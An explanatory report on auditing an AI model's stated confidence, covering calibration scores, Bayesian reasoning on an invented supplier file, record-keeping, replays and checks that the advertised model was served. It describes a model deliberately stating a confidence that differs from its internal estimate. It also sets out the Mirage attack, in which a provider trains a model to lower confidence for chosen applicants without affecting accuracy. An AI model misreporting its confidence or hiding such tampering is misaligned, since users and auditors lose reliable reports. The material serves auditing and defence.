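# Auditing an AI's stated confidence after the fact, one decision at a time

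## Stated probabilities, calibration and scores

A large language model, an AI system that answers in text, can give a probability for what it writes, such as "I am 80% sure" or 0.80 beside a forecast. This number is the model's stated confidence. People use it to decide which answers to check, and automated systems use it to decide whether to act, stop or ask a person. Auditing a stated confidence after the fact means checking, once the outcome of a single decision is known, whether the number reflected the evidence the model had at the time.

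Researchers have good tools for judging many stated probabilities together, several of them borrowed from weather forecasting, but model developers mostly don't publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found scores on dozens of benchmarks but no measurement of calibration, which is roughly the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did include a calibration measurement.

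### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and the model wrote both in a single reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead collects the number afterwards, using a prompt that contains the question, the model's full answer and a request for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). In both cases, the model generates the number by the same process as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

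Stated probabilities also change with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each question and answer fixed and asked two models for their confidence again in equivalent terms, for instance by asking for the chance of being wrong and subtracting it from one. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8. This should concern anyone who acts at a cut-off, because the wording alone could change the decision.

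Researchers can also read token probabilities instead of asking the model to state its confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step its output layer gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Since long answers have tiny products, researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true or false, and read the probability of the token that stands for "true".

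A token probability measures how likely the model is to write particular words at a particular point, and it depends heavily on the text that comes before them. It is therefore not necessarily a better guide to the model's confidence than the number the model states. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured the token probability of the same answers after different lead-in text. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

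A researcher can estimate a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree, without asking it for a number. The researcher asks the same question K times, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of replies that match the most common one as the confidence. If 40 replies out of 50 match, the confidence is 0.8. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this method on OpenAI's 2025 gpt-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, the full-size gpt-4.1 reached agreement of 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. All 50 samples can rely on the same memorized shortcut or misconception, so repetition adds much less evidence than it seems to. Meyer and colleagues saw this in newer models too. DeepSeek Flash got nine of their trivia questions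 wrong, and on four of those, all three extra attempts repeated the wrong answer.

These signals can differ widely on the same question. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small open models the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge and reasoning test. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. Easier tests showed no such consistent gap, and there is no reason to expect one of that size from a much larger model. Still, an auditor has to know which kind of number they are auditing. It is usually the stated one, since users and downstream software receive only the text.

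### Calibration and four ways to score it

A set of probabilities is calibrated if, for each probability p, a share p of the cases given that probability turn out true. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialize, so checking it requires both the forecasts and the outcomes.

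Human forecasters miss this standard too. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when the forecast probability was 0.80 or higher.

Calibration is a property of a set of statements, not of any single statement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Good average calibration can therefore hide bad individual reports, a problem discussed in the section on testing against outcomes.

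Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on how far a set of answers falls short. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with bigger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and gets four right (0.8), and gives five at 0.6 and gets two right (0.4). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

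A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but a model can score zero without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the confidence bins.

AUROC (the name abbreviates "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") leaves the level of the numbers aside and looks only at their order. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins:

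AUROC = probability that (confidence of a random right answer > confidence of a random wrong answer)

Suppose two right answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Subtracting 0.2 from all four confidences would leave the AUROC at 0.75, so a model can have a good AUROC and useless probabilities.

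The Brier score works on single forecasts, and researchers then average it over many. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on the original version, while forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

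The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to work by Good in 1952, takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln (1 − p) if it does not

A forecast of 0.80 scores ln 0.80 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.20 = −1.61 if it does not.

Higher logarithmic scores are better, and the maximum is zero. In practice, the logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score for extreme forecasts. A forecast of 1.00 that turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity however good the other forecasts are.

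Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a reporter gets the best expected score by stating its actual credence (its degree of belief, expressed as a probability). The section on rewarding honest numbers explains why this rewards honesty.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Meyer and colleagues compared three signals on 99 trivia questions. They had no access to token probabilities, so their P(True) is also a number the model stated, in response to a follow-up request about its finished answer. Agreement is the share of three extra attempts that matched the original answer.

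| Model | Signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

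DeepSeek's P(True) is the odd row. The model got 90 of the 99 questions right, so somebody who wrote 0.91 beside every answer, without reading any of them, would have had a Brier score of about 0.083. P(True) did worse than that, at 0.132, and yet it put right answers above wrong ones 92% of the time. The order was good and the level was off: P(True) averaged 0.776 for a model that was right 91% of the time. (Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.)

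### Odds and likelihood ratios

Scores compare a probability with what happened. To compare it with the evidence, an auditor needs Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far evidence should move a probability. The theorem is easiest to use with odds.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so odds of 4 to 1 give 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80.

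The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 60% of reliable suppliers and 30% of unreliable ones can produce a glowing reference letter, the letter has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of reliability. That is quite weak evidence, since many unreliable suppliers can produce one too.

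For a claim and its negation, the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives in full, comes down to one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With even odds at the start (1 to 1), the letter brings them to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67.

A second piece of evidence means a second multiplication. The University of Dundee's *Parallel evidence schemes*, part of a guide to forensic evidence, allows simple multiplication for chains of evidence that are conditionally independent. Roughly, this means that once it is settled whether the claim is true, seeing one piece doesn't make the other any more or less likely. Otherwise, the second likelihood ratio has to take the first piece as already known. In the extreme case, the second piece is a photocopy of the letter. Given the original, the photocopy is just as probable whether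 the supplier is reliable or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### The supplier file

The following case is invented, and the rest of the report keeps coming back to it.

A buyer is considering an order with a new supplier and gives the file to an AI model. Half of such suppliers deliver on time, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The file contains two reference letters, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of on-time delivery. The odds become 1 × 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, and the model states a 0.80 probability of on-time delivery. The buyer signs because the probability is at least 0.75, the buyer's threshold, but the order arrives late.

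An auditor later learns that both letters recommending the supplier rest on the same inspection of its work. The second letter therefore added no evidence, and its likelihood ratio given the first was 1, not 2. The evidence supported odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. That is below 0.75, so the buyer should not have signed.

This mistake is common. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* describes experiments in which people who had to combine a lot of probabilistic evidence in their heads also double-counted or overvalued redundant testimony. The fifty matching samples from gpt-4.1 raise a similar problem of redundant evidence. The error here is only 13 percentage points, which might not matter if the buyer's threshold did not fall between the mistaken and correct probabilities.

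The late delivery alone is weak evidence against the forecast, because one such order in five would come late even if 0.80 were exactly right. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64. It would have been 0.04 had the order come on time, although the file would have held the same two letters, both based on a single inspection. Calibration, ECE and AUROC all describe sets of cases, and the auditor has only one, so the auditor still needs a way to judge whether 0.80 was a fair report for this file.

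## Deciding what the number should be checked against

An auditor could check the 0.80 in the supplier case against the real chance of on-time delivery, how often similar suppliers deliver on time, the probability the file supported, or the model's own estimate, if it had one. The same number can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another, so the auditor has to choose a standard before judging it.

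### How one number can pass and fail

Suppose the model missed that both letters rest on one inspection, and its internal estimate and stated confidence were both 0.80. The report was sincere because it matched the internal estimate, but it was unsupported because the file warranted only 0.67.

Now suppose the model made the same mistake internally but stated 0.67, perhaps because its training had rewarded cautious-sounding numbers. The buyer refuses to sign, which is the right decision on this evidence. The number is insincere, and the evidence supports it only by luck. On a file with two independent letters, the same habit would produce too low a number.

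A calibrated model can state a confidence that is neither supported by the evidence nor sincere. For example, a model might state 0.80 for each of 60 files that hold two good letters. In 30 files, both letters rely on the same inspection, the evidence supports 0.67, and 20 orders arrive on time. In the other 30, the letters are independent and the supplier also has a good delivery record. The evidence in those files supports 0.93, and 28 orders arrive on time. In total, 48 of the 60 orders arrive on time, which is exactly 80%, so a calibration check on all 60 files would show no error. But if the model's internal estimate for the buyer's supplier was 0.70, the 0.80 it stated was neither supported nor sincere.

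Weather forecasters have long drawn a similar distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's consistency, which is how well it matches the forecaster's own judgement, from its quality, which is how well it matches the weather. He adds value, the benefit to people who use the forecast. A buyer with a threshold of 0.60 would have lost nothing from an error of 13 percentage points. Leaving out the probability doesn't avoid the test. Murphy calls ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" in a passage quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*.

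Consistency is harder to check than the other kinds of goodness. Brooks and Doswell (1996) decline to assess it because they have no access to the forecasters' judgements. They point out that it is the only kind entirely under the forecaster's control, yet others can hardly verify it.

For a single forecast, Murphy's consistency and quality also don't test the reasoning from evidence to number. A forecaster can reason badly, report the resulting judgement faithfully and get lucky with the weather.

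### Does a single delivery have a true probability?

There may be no true chance that this supplier would deliver on time, though that would be the obvious standard. With enough detail about the factory, the trucks and the roads, someone might have predicted the late delivery with certainty. The true chance would then have been zero, and both 0.67 and 0.80 would have been wrong.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2018) considers a possible solution to this problem, which is that the rate among matching cases settles at some value short of certainty as one adds more background information about a person or a supplier. He finds little evidence that it does, and writes of "objective" individual risks that "there are no such things!" Evidence that the rate settles would be hard to collect, because each added detail shrinks the matching group until only the individual is left.

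Even someone who believes in them can't read them off the record. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is either 0 or 1. The two worlds would produce indistinguishable rainfall records. (The section on testing against outcomes covers the formal proofs.)

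Margins of error don't help either. In 2007, Hart and colleagues discussed a card game that a player wins three times in four. They gave the probability of winning a single deal as 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, so the interval doesn't describe anything.

That leaves group rates, but one case belongs to many groups, and the groups have different rates. This is called the reference class problem. The supplier's odds started at 1 to 1 because half of new suppliers deliver on time. Suppose this supplier also makes metal castings, 75% of casting makers deliver on time, and the buyer has no records of any other new casting maker. The odds would start at 3 to 1 if the auditor used the rate for casting makers instead.

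The letters count as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. If that ratio is the same in both groups, the two starting points give:

- new suppliers: 1 × 2 = 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67
- casting makers: 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86

The buyer's threshold of 0.75 lies between the two rates. With casting makers as the group, the buyer was right to sign, and the model's 0.80 was too low. The rates themselves don't determine which group to use.

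Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, splits the problem into two parts. The first is about what probability is, and he thinks it goes away once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. On this view, on-time delivery has one probability given that the supplier is new and another given that it makes castings, but no probability independent of any condition. The second part is about which of these probabilities to act on, and he concedes that it remains.

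Dawid gives a similar example, in which somebody wants to estimate the risk that Karl will fail a statistics exam. They could use Karl's failure rate in his other exams or the failure rate of the other statistics students. Both are reasonable, and they differ because they use different information. A better estimate would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam. Dawid says this is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics.

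Simple counting can sometimes resolve an apparent conflict between reference classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a well-known case of a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99, 0.10 or 0.33, depending on whether he is counted among all spectators, the scouts or the Canadians. But nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only person who does, so he must have paid. An auditor should try this kind of arithmetic before declaring that the records conflict.

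With many cases, people can test their disagreements. If two models often give clearly different probabilities, an auditor can collect the orders where the first model's number is much higher. If the first averages 0.80 on these orders and the second 0.60, at least one of them must be off by 0.10 or more, whatever share of the orders arrived on time. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein prove that correcting the worse model and repeating the process soon brings the two into near agreement, and that each correction improves accuracy. Roth and Tolbert say that getting two fairly accurate models to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases requires around 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

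This doesn't settle the few cases where the two models still differ. Roth and colleagues imagine a man in one of these cases, Kasey, who has no reason to care that the models agree about everyone else. They suggest giving such people extra human attention or the benefit of the doubt. That is a sensible policy, but it doesn't help determine what Kasey's number should have been.

Dawid also approaches the problem from the other direction, taking the forecasts for individuals as given and requiring them to match the frequencies in every group that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and meet this requirement must converge as cases accumulate, so the information more or less determines the right probabilities. But this result holds only in the limit. One could change the forecasts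 for any finite number of suppliers and still meet the requirement. Also, no method of computing forecasts can guarantee meeting it in every possible future.

The right probability depends on what information the forecaster has. In the 60 files, 0.80 is correct for someone who knows only that a file holds two good letters. Someone who also knows what lies behind the letters should say 0.67 for some files and 0.93 for the others, which average out to 0.80. Dawid advises using the deeper information if one has it, so the average doesn't justify an answer of 0.80 from a model that had the whole file.

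### How far the evidence fixes a number

It is therefore fair to judge the model's confidence only against what the information available to it supported, which may be less than the auditor knows. The figure of 0.67 assumes that the file revealed the shared inspection, for instance because both letters gave its date. If the auditor discovered the shared inspection only later, by telephoning the referees, it would be unfair to hold the model to 0.67.

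That doesn't rescue 0.80, though. A careful reader of two letters would allow for some chance, q, that they share a source. If they do, the second letter was bound to be good once the first was. If they don't, its probability is 60% for a reliable supplier and 30% for an unreliable one, as before. Given the first letter, the second one therefore has

likelihood ratio = (q + 0.6 × (1 − q)) ÷ (q + 0.3 × (1 − q))

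When q is 0.1, the ratio is 1.73 and the probability of on-time delivery is 0.78. When q is 0.5, the ratio is 1.23 and the probability is 0.71. To get 0.80, the model would have to rule out a shared source completely.

If nothing in the file settles q, the auditor faces a dispute in epistemology. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivists think it sometimes allows several. The philosopher Roger White, who defended uniqueness in 2005, argued that if evidence permitted opposite conclusions, one might as well take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random instead of weighing the evidence. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people can reason by different standards, for example by giving more or less weight to simple explanations, and that someone who trusts her own standards has a reason to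 follow them but no reason to trust the pill.

The pill argument is persuasive when the choice is between believing something and denying it, but much less persuasive when the choice is between 0.71 and 0.78. Even if exactly one number is rational, nobody has a general procedure for finding it. An auditor can instead work out the lowest and highest probabilities that reasonable assumptions allow, and call a stated number unsupported only if it falls outside that range. If q could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, then a stated 0.80 is unsupported whether or not exactly one number is rational.

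A stated 0.76 would pass. The auditor also couldn't say that the buyer should have refused to sign, because the threshold of 0.75 lies inside the range. A range is less satisfying than a single right answer, and it gives the auditor some room to cheat, because any number will pass if the range is wide enough. The auditor should set the range for q before checking whether the order arrived.

An auditor can also check a model's stated confidence against its own other probability estimates. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do this in *BASIL* to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with users. They ask a model how probable an outcome is before it considers a piece of evidence, how probable the evidence is if the outcome happens and if it doesn't, and how probable the outcome is given the evidence. They then use Bayes' theorem to calculate from the first three answers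 what the last one should be. The check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

In the supplier case, suppose the model gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.67 after the first letter and rates the second letter as equally likely whether or not the delivery is on time. Its final probability should then still be 0.67, and a stated 0.80 would contradict its own answers. But if the model instead treats the letters as independent evidence, 0.80 follows and passes the check, even if the letters aren't independent. The check can therefore supplement the auditor's own reading of the file but can't replace it.

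### Whether the model has an estimate to report

A number can be sincere or insincere only if the model has an estimate of its own. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine whether models have credences, meaning real internal states that help explain what they do. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person, and that distinction makes sense only if the model might have some confidence to report.

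Whether it does is another matter. Keeling and Street consider credences in language models plausible but unproven. A model's reports of its own confidence are poor evidence, because training teaches models to imitate people, who talk about their confidence all the time. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and do better than chance. But a state that carries information about truth need not be a degree of belief. If the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could use those too. (The section on internal signals covers experiments of this kind.)

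The most worrying claim for an auditor is that, even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not be accurate. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so it could have written a different number.

Asking many times and counting the answers brings in another problem, because the counts depend on a setting called temperature. The user chooses it, and it controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier words. For two possible one-word answers, their formula for token probabilities reduces to

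odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 the model answers "yes" to "Will the order arrive on time?" 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and the model answers "yes" 94% of the time. At temperature 2 they become 2 to 1, or 67%. The model's weights are the same in each case, so if the model has a credence, it can't equal all three frequencies. Keeling and Street accept that temperature 1, the usual value in training, is a principled choice if the sampling leaves no words out. But they see no established reason why the frequencies at that temperature should reveal a credence.

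It's unclear how to convert token probabilities, which attach to words, into credences, which attach to propositions. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "sure" 0.10, "no" 0.15, "probably" 0.20 and irrelevant words 0.05. Counting only "yes" gives a credence of 0.50. Adding "sure", which means the same thing, gives 0.60. Dividing that by the total for "yes", "sure" and "no" gives 0.80. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "probably", which is a good answer, and there is no obvious way to combine a 20% chance of saying "probably" with a 50% chance of saying "yes". Any such rule would also have to favour one wording of the question over others that mean the same.

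Randomness in a single stated number is a minor problem, because an auditor can ask fifty times and look at the spread. The missing mechanism is more serious, because after the noise has averaged out, someone still has to explain why the average should be the model's own estimate rather than just the number that people in the training data tend to give about suppliers with two good letters.

One response is to do without internal estimates. Atwell and colleagues treat stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and do not assume that anything inside the model corresponds to them. An auditor can still check whether a number fits the evidence, or whether a model contradicts itself, but can no longer check sincerity, because a model with no estimate of its own has nothing to misreport.

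### Choosing by purpose

For liability, the best standard is what the available evidence supported. If the buyer sues the company that provides the model, the late delivery proves little, and the model's sincerity doesn't matter, since a sincere mistake costs the buyer just as much. The parties will still argue about the starting rate and about q. Dawid suggests, for parole decisions, that the law could specify which characteristics an assessment should take into account. This ignores some relevant information but gives numbers that people can check against real rates, and anyone who thinks it left out something important about their case could appeal. A contract could do the same for suppliers by naming the group used to set the starting odds and requiring a check on whether references share a source. The parties would then have agreed on a reference class in advance, even though nobody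 had shown it to be the one correct class.

A developer who wants to improve the model should mostly check its stated confidence against frequencies over many cases, sorted into groups such as files with shared and unshared sources. One supplier's true chance doesn't matter for this purpose. The model's internal estimate can still help locate the fault, if someone can measure it. When the model states 0.80, an internal estimate of 0.80 would mean that its reasoning about redundant letters needs work, while an internal 0.67 would point to a problem in how it reports its confidence.

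Detecting deceit requires checking the stated number against the model's internal estimate. The buyer would see the same 0.80 from a model that arrived at it by mistakenly counting the inspection twice and from a model that estimated 0.67 but stated 0.80 because its training had rewarded signed orders.

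## Keeping a record that can be audited later

To judge whether the file supported the 0.80, an auditor needs the file exactly as the model received it. By the time the late order arrives, the buyer may have added documents to the file and the provider may have replaced the model. Someone therefore has to save a copy of the file and record the model version when the model gives its answer.

### What to store

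| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The full input, including instructions and retrieved documents | To work out what probability the evidence supported |
| The source and date of each document | To spot two letters that rest on one inspection |
| The exact model version | To replay the decision on the same model |
| The sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed (the starting value for the random choices) | To tell chance from a change in the model |
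| The wording of the confidence question | To ask in the same way again |
| The full answer and the stated number | To know what the buyer saw |
| The rule for what counts as on time | To stop anyone from choosing the rule after the delivery |
| Token probabilities and activations, if available | To compare the stated number with internal signals |
| A timestamp and a cryptographic commitment | To show that nobody edited the record later |

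The input needs the most care to record. Many AI systems search a collection of documents and pass only excerpts to the model. If the search had left out the line in the second letter that dated the inspection, 0.67 would be too strict a standard. The record should therefore include the text the model received. A link isn't enough, because the linked page can change.

A product name doesn't identify a model, since a provider can update the model behind the name. Meyer and colleagues warn that such updates can change both the answers and the calibration, so they tie their results to the versions and dates they recorded. They couldn't record a temperature value for Claude Sonnet 5 because the service they used didn't accept a temperature setting. They know only that the model ran at the provider's default.

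The rule for scoring the outcome is easy to leave out of the record. Meyer and colleagues first scored trivia answers with a program that matched text, and it treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. After they checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909. When a scorer marks a right answer wrong, high confidence in that answer looks like overconfidence. In the supplier case, people could disagree about whether an order is on time if it reaches the port on the due date and the warehouse two days later.

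A cryptographic commitment is much harder to fake than a timestamp in the provider's own database, which the provider can edit. On the day of the decision, the provider runs the record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the buyer. Changing even one digit of the record produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same string. At the audit, the provider hands over the record, and the auditor hashes it again and checks that the result matches the buyer's string. The record should also include a long random number that the provider keeps secret until the audit. Otherwise, anyone who had the string and knew the rest of the record could find the stated probability by trying every value from 0.00 to 1.00 until the hash matched.

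A commitment doesn't prove that the original record was true or complete. A provider could commit to two records, one with a confidence of 0.80 and one with 0.67, and later reveal the more convenient one. The buyer can prevent this by accepting only one commitment per decision.

### Asking for the number afterwards

If nobody saved the model's stated confidence, the auditor can give the model the same file and ask again, but this is a new measurement and may not match the old one. The rewordings that Meyer and colleagues tried changed the confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and by at least 0.2 for some answers. Some answers crossed the 0.8 threshold as a result.

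Some of that movement could be chance, because Meyer and colleagues didn't repeat the identical question as a control. Chance can't explain much of it for DeepSeek Flash, though, because they ran its self-assessments at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. One rewording still produced the largest average change, 0.084. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at its default setting, so its changes of 0.053 and 0.066 may reflect both wording and chance.

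The auditor also can't correct for the wording afterwards, because its effect isn't consistent. The same paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927.

A model asked for its confidence after the late delivery may also have access to the outcome. With web search, it might find a complaint about the supplier. For a public event such as an election, a newer version may have been trained on the result. The question itself can reveal the outcome, since people seldom investigate a forecast about an order that arrived on time.

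### How many replays to run

Even with a complete record, a single replay is weak evidence. When sampling involves chance, the same model might state 0.72 for the file in one run and 0.84 in the next. The auditor can average many runs, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is then

margin = 1.96 × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of runs and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far the stated numbers typically lie from their average. Solving for n gives

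n = (1.96 × s ÷ margin)²

With a standard deviation of 0.08, fixing the average within 0.02 takes (1.96 × 0.08 ÷ 0.02)² = 61.5, or 62 runs.

The standard deviation of 0.08 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. If numbers follow a bell curve, two random draws differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the largest average change that Meyer and colleagues found would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.074. But their changes came from new wordings, and some answers moved much more than others. An auditor should replay the actual file perhaps twenty times, measure the spread and then work out how many more runs are needed. A standard deviation of 0.04 would require 16 runs in total, while 0.15 would require 217.

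In the supplier case, ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.08 give a margin of 0.05. That is small enough to tell an average of 0.80 from one of 0.67, so a margin of 0.02 isn't needed. Replays with altered evidence need more runs for the same precision because the auditor compares two noisy averages. Estimating the difference to within 0.02 would take 123 runs of each version.

The average describes what the model tends to state for this file, but the buyer acted on a single run. Suppose 62 replays average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the values are normally distributed, about one run in ten would give 0.80 or more, so the recorded 0.80 is no sign of tampering. Only about 27% of runs would exceed the buyer's threshold of 0.75 and lead the buyer to sign.

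More runs reduce only this random error. If the model counts the shared inspection twice in every run, the average of a thousand runs will be precise but will still contain the double-counting error.

### Checking which model produced the number

Replays are useful only if they use the model that produced the original number. Even someone with the model's weights, the settings and the seed may not reproduce the 0.80 exactly, because ordinary AI servers don't guarantee identical results, even at temperature 0. Computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum slightly affects the total, and servers can change that order depending on how many requests they process together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. A provider can make its results repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations,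 though this usually makes the model run slower.

Outsiders usually don't have a commercial model's weights and can only send requests through its API, the interface that other software uses, but they can still test statistically whether the API serves the advertised model. In *SLICE*, Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) consider a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. They asked for random digits, using the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 as the advertised model and the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the substitute. Each model's "random" digits have their own patterns, which give a clue to which model answered.

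The auditor considers many possible shares of substituted replies, such as 0%, 10% and 30%. For each share, the auditor compares every new reply with ten reference replies drawn from that mix of the two models. A scoring function rates how strongly each reply points to some other share, and the auditor calculates

factor = 11 × score of the new reply ÷ sum of all eleven scores

This factor averages 1 if the share being tested is the true one. The auditor multiplies the factors as replies arrive and rules out a share once its product reaches 10. The product for the true share has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the auditor looks, so the auditor can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Cortinovis and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 300 replies each, with 10% of replies substituted, and the method stayed within its error limit. IRIS, an earlier method that assumes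 a fixed number of replies, exceeded the limit when the auditor checked repeatedly.

This method estimates how many replies came from the cheaper model, but it can't determine which model answered the buyer. It also requires samples from both models. Because it tests the API at the time of the audit, perhaps months after the decision, a buyer who wants this evidence should run the test close to the decision and save the result with the record.

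A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider commits to the model's weights, as it does to the record, and later proves that running the model on the recorded input gives the recorded output, without revealing anything else about the weights. For a language model, the proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token. Even a perfect proof would not show that the provider had built the model to give honest confidence numbers.

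### How a provider can lower confidence for chosen people

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model makes no decision when its confidence is below a threshold. The lender lowers the model's confidence for these applicants only, calls their cases uncertain and puts the applicants through a long review that discourages them from continuing.

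They call this attack Mirage. The provider trains the model normally on everyone outside the chosen group. For people inside it, the provider trains the model towards the following probabilities, where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the provider chooses:

right answer: ε + (1 − ε) ÷ C

each wrong answer: (1 − ε) ÷ C

With two possible answers and ε = 0.2, the right answer gets a confidence of 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0.4. The model still picks the right answer, so an audit of its accuracy finds nothing unusual. But a lender with a confidence threshold of 0.7 can call the case uncertain.

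A proof of correct computation doesn't expose the attack, because the altered model does compute 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues prove that this kind of tampering is always possible in a standard feed-forward network. The provider can add neurons that detect inputs within chosen ranges, such as ages under 35, and change the model's scores only for those inputs. A proof that also covered training could rule this out, but such proofs are practical only for simple models.

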